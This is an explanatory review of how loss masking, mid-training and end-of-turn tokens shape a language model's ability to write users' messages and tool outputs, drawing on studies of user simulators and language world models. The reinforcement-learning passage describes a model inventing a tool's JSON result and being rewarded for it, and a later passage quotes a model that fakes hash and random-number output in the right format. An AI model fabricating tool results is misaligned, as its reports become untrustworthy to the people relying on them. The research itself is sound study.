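A masked token still affects the assistant's predictions. To predict the "4" in "It's 4 °C in Oslo", the model has to use the JSON, so the penalty on that token also changes how the network processes the JSON. *ACC* (2026) points out that tool results influence ordinary agent fine-tuning only in this indirect way. It argues that the influence is weak when the assistant needs a result many turns later, because most of the training signal concerns the next call. The model thus learns to extract what the assistant needs from a tool result but isn't trained to write one.

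The same weights produce every speaker's text, and the masked loss contains no term that makes the user's or the tools' words less likely. Chat training does change how the model responds to an instruction. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a chat model should answer rather than continue with a request for a cake recipe. In the paper's experiments, models fine-tuned on replies alone, with no instructions in the data, still learned to follow instructions. This suggests that the base models already had much of the connection between requests and replies.

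Training a model only on the assistant's replies can still change how it predicts the other speakers' text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) compared three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning with a loss on replies only. They measured the average log-probability per token of the prompts and the replies in the training data. The prompts became less likely after fine-tuning, although they were part of the models' input throughout. The replies' probability hardly changed in two of the three models.

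This is direct evidence of drift, but it covers only part of the question. The researchers didn't measure tool results, and they measured each prompt with nothing before it, whereas a user's second message depends on the answer to the first. A lower probability may also partly reflect a change in style or confidence rather than lost knowledge. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that training aimed only at the assistant's replies could make a model write sensible user follow-ups more often, so drift doesn't always make the user's part worse.

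### Scoring the user's words as well

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking prompts in fine-tuning: predicting prompts wastes training signal, and the model may memorize them instead of learning to answer them. Experiments can test both claims, unlike the argument about advantages.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, computed the training loss on the instructions as well as the replies, leaving out only the chat template's tokens. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, an open base model from 2023. The base model averaged 49.32 on 18 standard language tasks. After training on one set of about 3,000 examples, the average was 46.58 when the loss covered only the replies and 48.95 when it covered the instructions too. So reply-only training had damaged some of the model's existing abilities, and including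 the instructions in the loss prevented most of the damage.

AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with those of an older model. On this benchmark, scoring the instructions raised the win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% with one dataset, but made almost no difference with LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Shi and colleagues found the method most useful when the prompts were long and the replies short, or when there were few examples. They attribute the gains to less overfitting, because the models had a higher loss on their training data and a lower loss on new data. They don't propose the method as a general replacement for reply-only training.

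Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompts and replies separate weights in the training loss, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and trained five models on three datasets, for a total of 525 runs. Reply-only loss never had the best average score. Full weight on both prompts and replies was best in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat reply-only loss by 6.55% on average and were usually smaller for prompts than for replies.

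That average overstates what a developer could expect, because it compares reply-only loss with the best of 35 settings, chosen after the results were known. The two studies also had different findings on when scoring prompts helps. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher when replies were long relative to prompts, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues reported. But that correlation is based on only three datasets, too few to settle the question.

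They also found that in the Llama and Gemma models, the best weights made prompts about as likely per token as replies, which more than reversed the drift. With the largest dataset, computing the loss only on the prompts improved the base models on four of the five benchmarks. One would expect this improvement if writing the user's messages and writing the assistant's replies draw on shared knowledge.

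### Transcripts in late pretraining

Some developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller, selected set of texts. These increasingly include conversations and records of agents using tools. For example, Laguna's mid-training used about 60 billion tokens, of which 30% were general chat and 30% were coding and agent data.

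Peng and colleagues compared masked and unmasked mid-training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model. They trained two versions, each on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens of agent records. For one version, they computed the loss on every token in the records, and for the other, they masked the system prompts, user requests and tool results. They then fine-tuned both versions the same way, with a loss on the assistant's text only.

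The unmasked version did better on six of seven benchmarks, by 0.1 to 2.8 points, and worse on the seventh by 1.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 53.6% and the masked version 53.2%. A model with no mid-training scored 42.1%. For the same amount of text, more tokens counted toward the unmasked version's training loss, which may explain some of its lead. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a 2-billion-parameter model, found instead that masking improved the average score on a benchmark of agent skills by 0.4%.

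The choice therefore seems to have little effect on the assistant's task performance. It could have a much larger effect on how well the model writes user requests and tool results, since only unmasked training teaches the model to write them in the format of an agent's transcript. These comparisons measured task scores, so they didn't test this.

What a model learns from unmasked transcripts also depends on who wrote them. For some of Youtu-LLM's data, one language model played the user and another played the assistant, with instructions to add vague statements, repeated requests and spelling errors to the user's messages. Peng and colleagues started from real tasks but clarified the users' instructions and tidied the tools' responses. A model trained to predict every token of such data would learn to write like another model imitating a user, or to produce tool output that is cleaner than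 real output.

A fine-tuning mask alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has been trained to predict the other parts of a conversation. *Safety Mid-Training* contrasts the two stages, with the restriction to assistant tokens applying only in fine-tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, likewise lists the assistant's tokens as the target of fine-tuning, which follows pretraining on general text.

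OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed which tokens they score at each stage of training their current models, or whether they use unmasked transcripts in late pretraining. OpenAI says it tunes its models to play one participant, but it could do that with or without scoring the other participants' tokens. Benchmark results wouldn't reveal the practice either, if masking makes as little difference as it did in the open experiments.

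### Learning to stop

The end-of-turn token after the assistant's reply is part of the chat template, but the model has to write it, so it needs a loss weight of 1. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), on a small model for the Luganda language, states that its mask scores both the assistant's response and the marker that ends it.

Every scored token in a reply helps teach the model when to stop. After "It's 4 °C in Oslo", the next token is a comma, so training makes stopping there less likely. After the final period, the next token is the end-of-turn token, so training makes stopping there more likely. The model also learns to stop after the closing brace of a tool call, where the tool's result comes next. If the mask left out the end-of-turn token, fine-tuning would teach the model what to write in a reply but never reward it for finishing one.

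Developers introduce these tokens at different stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a trial that added chat data with its special tokens to mid-training. The resulting base model kept producing the tokens during tests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When ordinary text replaced the special tokens in the same template, the score was 46.02. Its developers removed the template from mid-training and left the special tokens for fine-tuning.

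Laguna's developers introduced their new role tags in mid-training. In the larger of their two models, the tags' untrained internal representations made training unstable. They fixed this by setting each tag's initial representation to the average of the representations of the ordinary word pieces that spell it, then running a short warm-up.

The usual mask also covers the token right after the end-of-turn token. In the Oslo string, that token is part of a user tag or a tool tag. Its weight is 0, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to write it or avoid it. Shi and colleagues left the template's tokens out of the loss even when they applied it to instructions. The model's prediction after the end-of-turn token therefore comes from earlier training, plus any drift caused by fine-tuning.

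Most of the separation between speakers therefore depends on the end-of-turn token and on the harness that stops the model when the token appears. If either fails, the model continues the text with the same weights.

Even a small error rate adds up in a long task. Suppose the model gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 99.9% wherever it belongs, and the software samples from the model's distribution unchanged. Over 300 tool calls, the chance of missing it at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. After a miss, the model may just add a sentence and stop, rather than write another speaker's text.

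Reinforcement learning also trains the end-of-turn token, because the model writes it. Laguna's recipe gives a reward of −0.1 to an attempt with a malformed tool call or a violation of the chat template, which discourages some errors at the boundary. But the mask depends only on who wrote a token. If a model keeps writing after its call to get_weather and produces the JSON result itself, that JSON counts as the model's own text and has a weight of 1. Unless a check catches it, a good score for the final answer would make the model more likely to invent a result again.

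## How well models write the user's messages

Chat training rarely teaches a model to predict the user's words, so its skill at writing them comes mostly from earlier training. The quality of the messages also depends on how researchers prompt the model. They can have a base model continue a dialogue, or end a chat-tuned model's input with the tag that opens a user message. The most common method is role-play, where researchers tell a chat-tuned model to act as a user and treat its reply as the user's message.

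### Base models

A base model can act as an assistant without any chat training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic built such an assistant by placing sample conversations between a person and a helpful AI before the user's question. The base model continued the pattern, which had two speakers, so it could write the person's next line as easily as the assistant's.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven open base models with their chat-tuned versions. Each model wrote the next human message eight times for dialogues from five collections, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and travel-planning sessions between two people. The base models received the dialogue as ordinary text, and the chat-tuned models also received instructions to continue as the user.

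If a model's distribution matched people's exactly, its average loss would be the same on real messages as on messages it had sampled itself. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, reports both losses. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a loss of about 3.7 bits per token on people's messages and 4.4 on its own. The chat-tuned version had a loss of 6.4 bits on people's messages and only 1.7 on its own, so its messages were far more uniform than real ones. Chat tuning had a much smaller effect on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose loss on people's messages rose from 3.4 to 3.7 bits. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the training recipe.

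The travel-planning dialogues illustrate this uniformity. In one, the person playing the traveler had a list of private wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other person opened by asking how they were, the traveler said they were fine, and so did the base model. The chat-tuned model said it was fine and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat-tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

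Kang and colleagues also compared the order in which speakers perform acts such as informing and requesting, and the chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people slightly better than its base version did. Base models can also wander off the subject or lose track of what the person wanted. To address this, the researchers had a base model write several candidate messages and a chat-tuned model pick one without rewriting it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety and came closer to people's ordering of requests and answers than either kind of model alone.

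Kang argues that researchers have mistaken a failure of role-play for a failure of language models in general. In Kang's view, a base model averages over all the people who might have written the text so far, as in the hidden-variable formula for the user's next message, and chat training replaces them with a single helpful voice. To narrow the average to one person, Kang starts the text with a long first-person life story written by a base model. On three Pew Research Center surveys, prompting base models with such stories came closer to the real spread of opinions than earlier methods of describing a persona did.

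Kang and colleagues report that both kinds of model struggle to write as someone who doesn't know what the model knows. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

The comparison is good evidence against role-play, but because the prompt changed along with the training, it doesn't show what a chat-tuned model would write under the user tag.

### Questions from an empty user turn

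Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's chat-tuned Llama-3-Instruct only the tag that opens a user turn. Each model wrote a question or request a user might type, then ended the turn. The researchers put that text back into the template as a normal user message and had the same model answer it.

Repeating this produced 4 million questions with answers, 3 million of them from the smaller model. On a server with four graphics processors, writing those 3 million questions took about an hour and a half, and answering them took 50 hours.

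More than half of the larger model's questions were requests for information. The next most common were requests for creative writing, advice, planning and math. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated most of the questions as average or better, and a safety classifier found potentially harmful content in less than 1% of the data. The ratings deserve some caution because Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also one of the two models that wrote the questions. A high rating also isn't evidence that a question is realistic, because real requests are often vague or badly typed.

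When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model on these data, it performed about as well on some tasks as the chat version Meta had tuned on more than 10 million examples.

Xu and colleagues say the method works even on models whose developers masked the users' instructions during chat training. They suggest that models keep an implicit memory of what instructions look like, but leave the question to later research. The models could also have learned this from pretraining or mid-training on unmasked conversations.

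The models were less reliable at writing later user messages. When the researchers added a second user tag after the answer, the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes failed to write as the user, so the researchers had to add a system prompt that specified the role. Unlike an opening question, a follow-up has to fit both the user's aim and the assistant's answer.

### Reacting to an answer

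Shekkizhar and colleagues tested how 11 open chat-tuned models write a user's follow-up messages: eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks in math, science and instruction following, then wrote the next message under the user tag.

A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to, reacted to or built on specific content in the conversation. Repeating the question, continuing as the assistant, writing planning notes and setting a new task all counted as failures. GPT-5.4 mini classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 90% of the messages the annotators checked.

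Most of the tests used greedy decoding (temperature 0), in which the software always picks the most likely token. Genuine follow-ups were rare under this setting. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, five of the eight Qwen models produced none. The best greedy results were on difficult science questions, where gpt-oss-20b reached about 21%.

The model families failed in different ways. Across the benchmarks, the Qwen models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases. The gpt-oss models usually repeated or checked the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 most often wrote planning notes. When the models succeeded, their messages could be lifelike. For example, after GLM-4.7 had written a short and a long cover letter, it wrote a user message complaining that the short one was too long and asking for further cuts.

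The picture changed at temperature 1, at which the software samples from the model's distribution without altering it. Here are the results for the Qwen3.5 family on GSM8K, in percent:

| Parameters | Math problems solved | Genuine follow-ups, greedy | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| 2 billion | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 4 billion | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
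| 9 billion | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 27 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 35 billion (3 billion active) | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 |

Accuracy rises with size almost without exception, but the follow-up rate has no clear trend. The smallest model wrote more follow-ups at temperature 1 than five of the seven larger ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model's follow-up rate rose from 1.5% under greedy decoding to 35.9% with sampling. The larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K even with sampling. The smaller one reached 47% on GPQA Diamond, but that figure may be too high, because the judge accepted as genuine one gpt-oss message that was plainly the model's own reasoning about a chemistry problem, leaked into the user's turn.

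Greedy decoding can understate this ability, because an exact repeat of the question is a single string, while a follow-up can be worded in thousands of ways. Suppose follow-ups have a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over a thousand wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.06%, so an exact repeat with a probability of 1% is still more likely than any one of them. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time rather than a whole message, but the effect is similar. The rate at temperature 1 is more informative because it estimates the total probability of follow-ups. For the 27-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, that total was about 22%, so even there most of the probability went to failures.

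The benchmark questions also give a user little reason to reply. Someone who gets the right answer to a school math problem will often leave without replying, and the probe can't count silence as a correct prediction. Shekkizhar and colleagues also used real conversations, removing the last user message and having the model write a replacement. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model produced genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time on a set of health conversations, compared with 2% or less on the benchmarks.

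In two controls, the researchers changed the assistant's answer to see whether the user's message would change too. In one, they cut off roughly the last quarter of the answer. A sensible user would then ask for the rest, and gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 sometimes did. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate rose from 0% to 24.2% and GLM-4.7's rose from 1% to 55%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero.

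In the other control, the researchers added a general question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, this raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed 99% of its messages, but its follow-up rate hardly moved, and Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its messages. Some smaller differences in the study are unreliable, because it gives two greedy follow-up rates for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, 20.7% and 1.0%, with no change to the answers. The controls' largest effects are too big for such variation to explain easily.

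Finally, the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns. They built about 5,000 examples from 200 hard math problems and scored only the assistant's turns. Fine-tuning raised the greedy follow-up rate from 1% to 48% on IFBench and from 36.7% to 54.4% on the health conversations, but it reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning with the same aim raised the follow-up rates less, to 10% and 46.5%, and slightly improved GSM8K accuracy.

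### Models trained to be the user

Another approach is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 344,000 English conversations for training. The model took the assistant's replies as input and learned to predict the user's messages, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

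A conversation with K user messages yields K + 1 training examples. Each includes a short description of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. The description is deliberately vague, because a model given a full specification would copy it out. In the first example, the model sees only the description and predicts the opening message. In each later example, it also sees the conversation up to that point and predicts the user's next message, except in the last, where it predicts a special token that means the user has left.

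The result was UserLM-8b, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. Naous and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o role-playing a user. They instructed GPT-4o to spread its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make occasional typing errors.

| Measure (0–100) | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation where the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
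| Naturalness, according to a detector of AI text | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the description | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the user's aim | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The score for ending a conversation reflects both false endings and missed ones. GPT-4o hardly ever ended a conversation. To test whether the models stayed in the user's role, the researchers had the user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it didn't know and ask the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually gave one, although the person it was playing had asked the question because they wanted an answer.

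Naous and colleagues then used the simulated users to test an assistant. GPT-4o played the assistant and attempted 65 math and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that cooperative simulated users make assistants look better than they are.

That may be true, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret. The researchers prevented UserLM-8b from ending the conversation, blocked some common opening words and filtered out exact repeats. They also discarded any message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. They placed none of these limits on the GPT-4o user, so some of the difficulty came from their rules. UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the required information and often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a name for the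 function, which can make an assistant fail through no fault of its own. No real users attempted the same tasks, so there is no human score to show whether 57.4% or 74.6% is more realistic.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of missing information. Its model, UserLM-2.0, was trained first on real users' messages and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for conveying the whole task, stopping at the right time and sounding like a real user. A simulated conversation counts as valid if it avoids basic errors, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the task and passes as human on at least one of three detectors.

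By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in role-play. Real conversations scored 80.2%. On tasks with seven separate requirements, the share of valid conversations fell to 12.6% for UserLM-2.0 but stayed at about 82% for real users.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored low mainly because of its style, with only about 10% of its conversations passing for human. Real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two other chat-tuned models playing users revealed 70% to 77%. Real users also wrote a median of 34 words per requirement, compared with 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 for UserLM-2.0. Assistants much more capable than the GPT-4o of 2025 therefore still write recognizably unlike users when they play one.

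The naturalness test is lenient, because fooling one detector is enough to pass. Gul and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each simulator. The detector for UserLM-2.0 gave that simulator's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being human. Real conversations averaged about 96% across all the separate detectors.

### Predicting people or pleasing a judge

These projects had to measure how human a message was, and the choice of measure strongly affected what the models learned. In the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, training a small model with a judge model's scores moved it away from people's real replies, and letting it reason before writing made the problem worse. The judge's score rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 out of 2, while the mean log-probability of the real replies fell from −4.4 to −10.2. Training with the judge also taught models to offer several alternative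 replies in parentheses.

Reasoning did help when the goal was to predict the real reply. Let x be the conversation so far, y the real reply and z the reasoning that the model writes in between. The probability of the reply is an average over all possible reasoning,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

which has the same form as the average over a user's hidden intentions. Computing it directly would take far too long, so Gandhi and colleagues trained on a lower bound:

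log p(y | x) ≥ Σ p(z | x) × log p(y | x, z)

The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. During training, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning for each conversation. Training reinforces the pieces that made the person's actual words more likely than the others did, and also improves the model's prediction of those words from the reasoning.

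In one of the paper's examples, a mother talking to her sick child decides to take the child to the doctor. The model that had learned to reason in this way had her offer to call the doctor and stay home that day. The model trained with ordinary log loss had her suggest that the child should perhaps go to the doctor, which is fluent but not what most mothers would say. One example is weak evidence, and the dialogues were between two people rather than a person and an assistant.

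Gul and colleagues found the same problem with judges in conversations with chatbots. With no reward for naturalness, 42% of their simulator's conversations passed for human. When a judge model scored naturalness, the figure fell to between 14% and 25%, depending on how they used the judge. A specially trained detector did no better when they left it unchanged, because the simulator converged on message lengths that the detector scored as human. Retraining the detector every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulator's latest output raised the figure to 71.8%.

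Human judges can mislead as well. Kang and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people comparing a GPT model with a real person took the model for the human 70% of the time. They point out that judges who are wrong this consistently can tell the two apart quite well but mislabel them. A model can win such comparisons by always giving the most typical human reply, but a thousand simulated users who all did so would lack the variety of a thousand real people. This problem also weakens the preference results in Gandhi and colleagues' study, but not their log-probability results, because a model that gives only typical replies has a high loss on the unusual things people write.

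### Lost, or present and seldom the most likely

The weak results of chat-tuned models may mean that chat training destroyed their ability to write as a user, or that they still have the ability but other continuations have become more likely.

The best evidence that chat training damages a model's ability to write the user's messages, rather than just hiding it, comes from Naous and colleagues. They trained one version of their user model from the Llama 3 base model and another from its chat-tuned version, on the same several hundred thousand real conversations. The version that started from the chat-tuned model scored 56.5 for naturalness, compared with 80.2 for the other, and copied more of its wording from the description, though it was slightly better at staying in role and keeping to the user's aim. If chat training had only hidden the ability, training on that many real conversations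 should have brought it back.

Other projects have done well starting from chat-tuned models, including Gul and colleagues' UserLM-2.0. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes simulators of individual users of a role-playing chatbot, each trained on fewer than 1,000 examples from one person. After a small comparison of base and chat-tuned versions, the researchers chose a chat-tuned Qwen model because judges could barely distinguish its messages from the real person's. Further training can therefore repair much of any damage from chat training.

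The likelihood measurements conflict as well. Kang reports that base models have a lower loss on people's messages than chat-tuned models do. Naous and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 3 before any user training. On WildChat users' messages, their figures convert to about 6.6 bits per token for the 8-billion-parameter base model and 4.7 for its chat-tuned version. The difference may come from the set-up. Kang gave the base models dialogues in ordinary text and measured only messages that followed earlier turns, while Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which have no earlier dialogue to help prediction. A base model that has never learned a chat template may also predict poorly after the template's tags.

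The second explanation fits follow-ups better. Some models that wrote none under greedy decoding did write them when sampled at temperature 1, and sampling can't add knowledge to a network. The gpt-oss-120b model almost never wrote one on GSM8K at any temperature, but it wrote many when the assistant's answer broke off. Collaborative training also supports this explanation, because it improved a model's follow-ups even on health advice. Its five thousand examples were built from math problems, with no penalty on the user's words, so they can hardly have taught the model how people respond to such advice.

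The kind of conversation used in chat training may explain why these models so often repeat the question. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that if most examples contain a single question and answer, a model learns that a user tag introduces a new question. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data. The same habit would help a model in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the tag came first and a new question was the right output.

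Chat training therefore seems to leave a model with most of the knowledge it needs to respond as a user, but to make such responses less likely and narrower in style. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested no base models, so it is uncertain how much of the change is due to chat training. Running their probe at temperature 1 on the base and chat-tuned versions of the same model would answer this more directly.

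## How well models write the output of programs and APIs

In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Jonas Degrave asked it to act as a Linux terminal, where people control a computer by typing commands, and to reply only with what the terminal would show. He created a file of jokes, and ChatGPT displayed its contents when he later asked for them. By the end of the session, ChatGPT was making up replies from an imaginary version of its own API. Willison (2022), a programmer, linked to Degrave's *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* on his blog and called the results "surprisingly realistic".

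ChatGPT also gave the right output for a short Python program that finds the first ten primes. It answered in about 10 seconds, while Degrave's computer took about 30 to run it. ChatGPT probably didn't work through the program's steps. It could have recognized what the program was for and written out a well-known list.

Other outputs had no basis in the conversation. ChatGPT wrote output showing that the simulated machine had an internet connection but no graphics processor, and that the current version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, was 1.12.1. That version came out in August 2022, and Degrave understood ChatGPT's training data to end in September 2021. Some later text may have reached the training data, or the model may have guessed the number by continuing the series of earlier versions, and the output doesn't show which.

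### What different outputs demand

Program output is easier to check than a user's message, because a researcher can usually run the program and compare the results. Some outputs are far easier to predict than others. The command "echo hello" prints "hello", which the model can copy. To predict the output of a program that sorts a list, the model has to pick the smallest remaining item at each step, but every item is in the input, and the items it has already written narrow the choice.

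Counting, like multiplication, is hard to do in a single step, but a model can reason in writing before it answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to predict how software responds. In one test, a model had to predict the output of a command that counts the bytes in a file whose contents it had seen several turns earlier. In its reasoning, it listed the characters one at a time, including the line breaks, and reached the correct total of 53.

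Many commands change something without printing anything. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called report.txt. A command to display that file many turns later should return an error. The transcript contains everything needed to predict the error, but the predictor has to work out the effect of the deletion and keep track of it.

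Such effects can form long chains. In one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, an agent requested a page from a web server on its own machine and passed the result to a JSON formatter. The server had never started because the software that runs it was missing. The request failed without a message, so the formatter received no input and reported a specific error about empty data. The model reasoned through each step and predicted that error.

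A file's SHA-256 hash is hard to predict even when the transcript contains the whole file. The file determines all 64 hexadecimal digits, but changing one character scrambles the whole hash, so a predictor has no partial rule like the one that gave the last digit of 17 × 24. A model that can't compute the hash has a 1/16 chance of guessing each digit and an expected loss of 64 × log₂ 16, or 256 bits. A model could write out the computation in its reasoning, but even a short file requires a couple of thousand exact operations on 32-bit numbers.

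A model can imitate some properties of a hash that it can't compute. Zuo and colleagues found outputs in which two identical files had identical hashes, as they should. A reader of such a transcript would have to run the real program to tell that the digits were wrong. Numbers from a random generator with a fixed starting value raise the same problem. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't work them out and would just use the right format.

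Live data, such as the temperature in Oslo, doesn't follow from the transcript at all, so more reasoning can't supply it.

### Predicting what code will do

Programmers publish a lot of code but seldom publish a record of what each line did when it ran. Suppose a program starts with x = 3, replaces x with 2x + 1 three times, and prints the result, 31. A model that has to write 31 immediately must do all three rounds of arithmetic in one prediction. If it first writes the intermediate values 7 and 15, each prediction needs only one round.

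Meta's Code World Model, released in 2025, learned from records of running code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict textual environments, reports that the model's developers ran Python programs and recorded what individual functions did. Given a program and its input, the model writes what the program would print, the value it would return and how it would end. Zuo and colleagues add that the model has 32 billion parameters and that its mid-training included records from Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. Running code is an easy way to produce training text with exact answers, but the survey notes that this approach works only for executable code.

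Agents also predict the results of their own commands. Zuo and colleagues examined the predictions that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model made in its reasoning while working on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. They counted a prediction as correct if its meaning matched what the terminal then returned. The model was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after reinforcement learning on predicting environments.

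These figures come from real tasks, but the model chose when to predict, and it may have done so mostly when the outcome was fairly clear or mostly when it was in doubt. The two versions also made their predictions at different points. Testing both on the same fixed set of commands would give a cleaner comparison.

### Five text environments

A language world model is a language model that predicts an environment's responses. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the survey, tested such models in five environments. ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks, SciWorld simulates school science experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures. WebShop imitates an online store, and StableToolBench contains calls to a wide range of APIs.

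In the first four environments, GPT-4o acted as the agent, and the researchers recorded between 40,000 and 70,000 attempts in each, including failures. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples. They then fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write the environment's next response. In the household and science games, the models also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't yet see, such as the contents of closed drawers.

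The first test measured one step at a time. A model received the real history up to some action, then had to write the response and mark whether the task was complete. Only an exact match counted. The table gives the best result for any model prompted with three examples, then two results for the trained Qwen model. The last column comes from a second, longer test.

| Environment | Best prompted model, exact matches (%) | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches (%) | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, consistency ratio |
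|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | – |

Exact matching is a harsh standard for the prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SciWorld, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13% with no examples to 49% with three. Three examples show how the game's replies are worded, but they can't teach a model much science. TextWorld can describe one situation in several ways, so a correct prediction may fail to match. On StableToolBench, the prompted models never matched a whole response and scored at most 14% on a measure of shared words, compared with 79% for the trained model. Their prompts contained no information about what a particular API would return or how the response would be worded.

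The models also needed different amounts of training data. In the three games, accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded attempts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. On WebShop, the models needed about 70,000 attempts. On StableToolBench, accuracy was still rising at 160,000, which makes sense because each new API has its own data and conventions.

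### How errors accumulate

The longer test let the models' mistakes carry forward. An agent worked through a whole task with the language model supplying every response. Li and colleagues then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment to see whether the task succeeded there too. They define the consistency ratio as

CR = (success rate on replay) / (success rate of the same agent working in the real environment)

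In WebShop, for example, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks in the real store, and 16.5% of its attempts in the simulated store succeeded on replay, which gives a ratio of 0.56. The ratios in the table are averages over seven agents.

These ratios are higher than the one-step results suggest. If every wrong response ruined an attempt and errors were independent, 98.6% accuracy on SciWorld would leave 0.986³⁰, or about 65%, of 30-step attempts intact, and 79.1% accuracy on WebShop would leave about 10% of ten-step attempts intact. Many errors must therefore be harmless, such as different wording or a wrong detail that the agent never uses.

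The serious errors in WebShop came mainly from search results. The model had to invent the products that a search would return, and an agent can't buy an invented product in the real store. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Evidently, the model could predict how the store worked and only needed to be told which products it sold.

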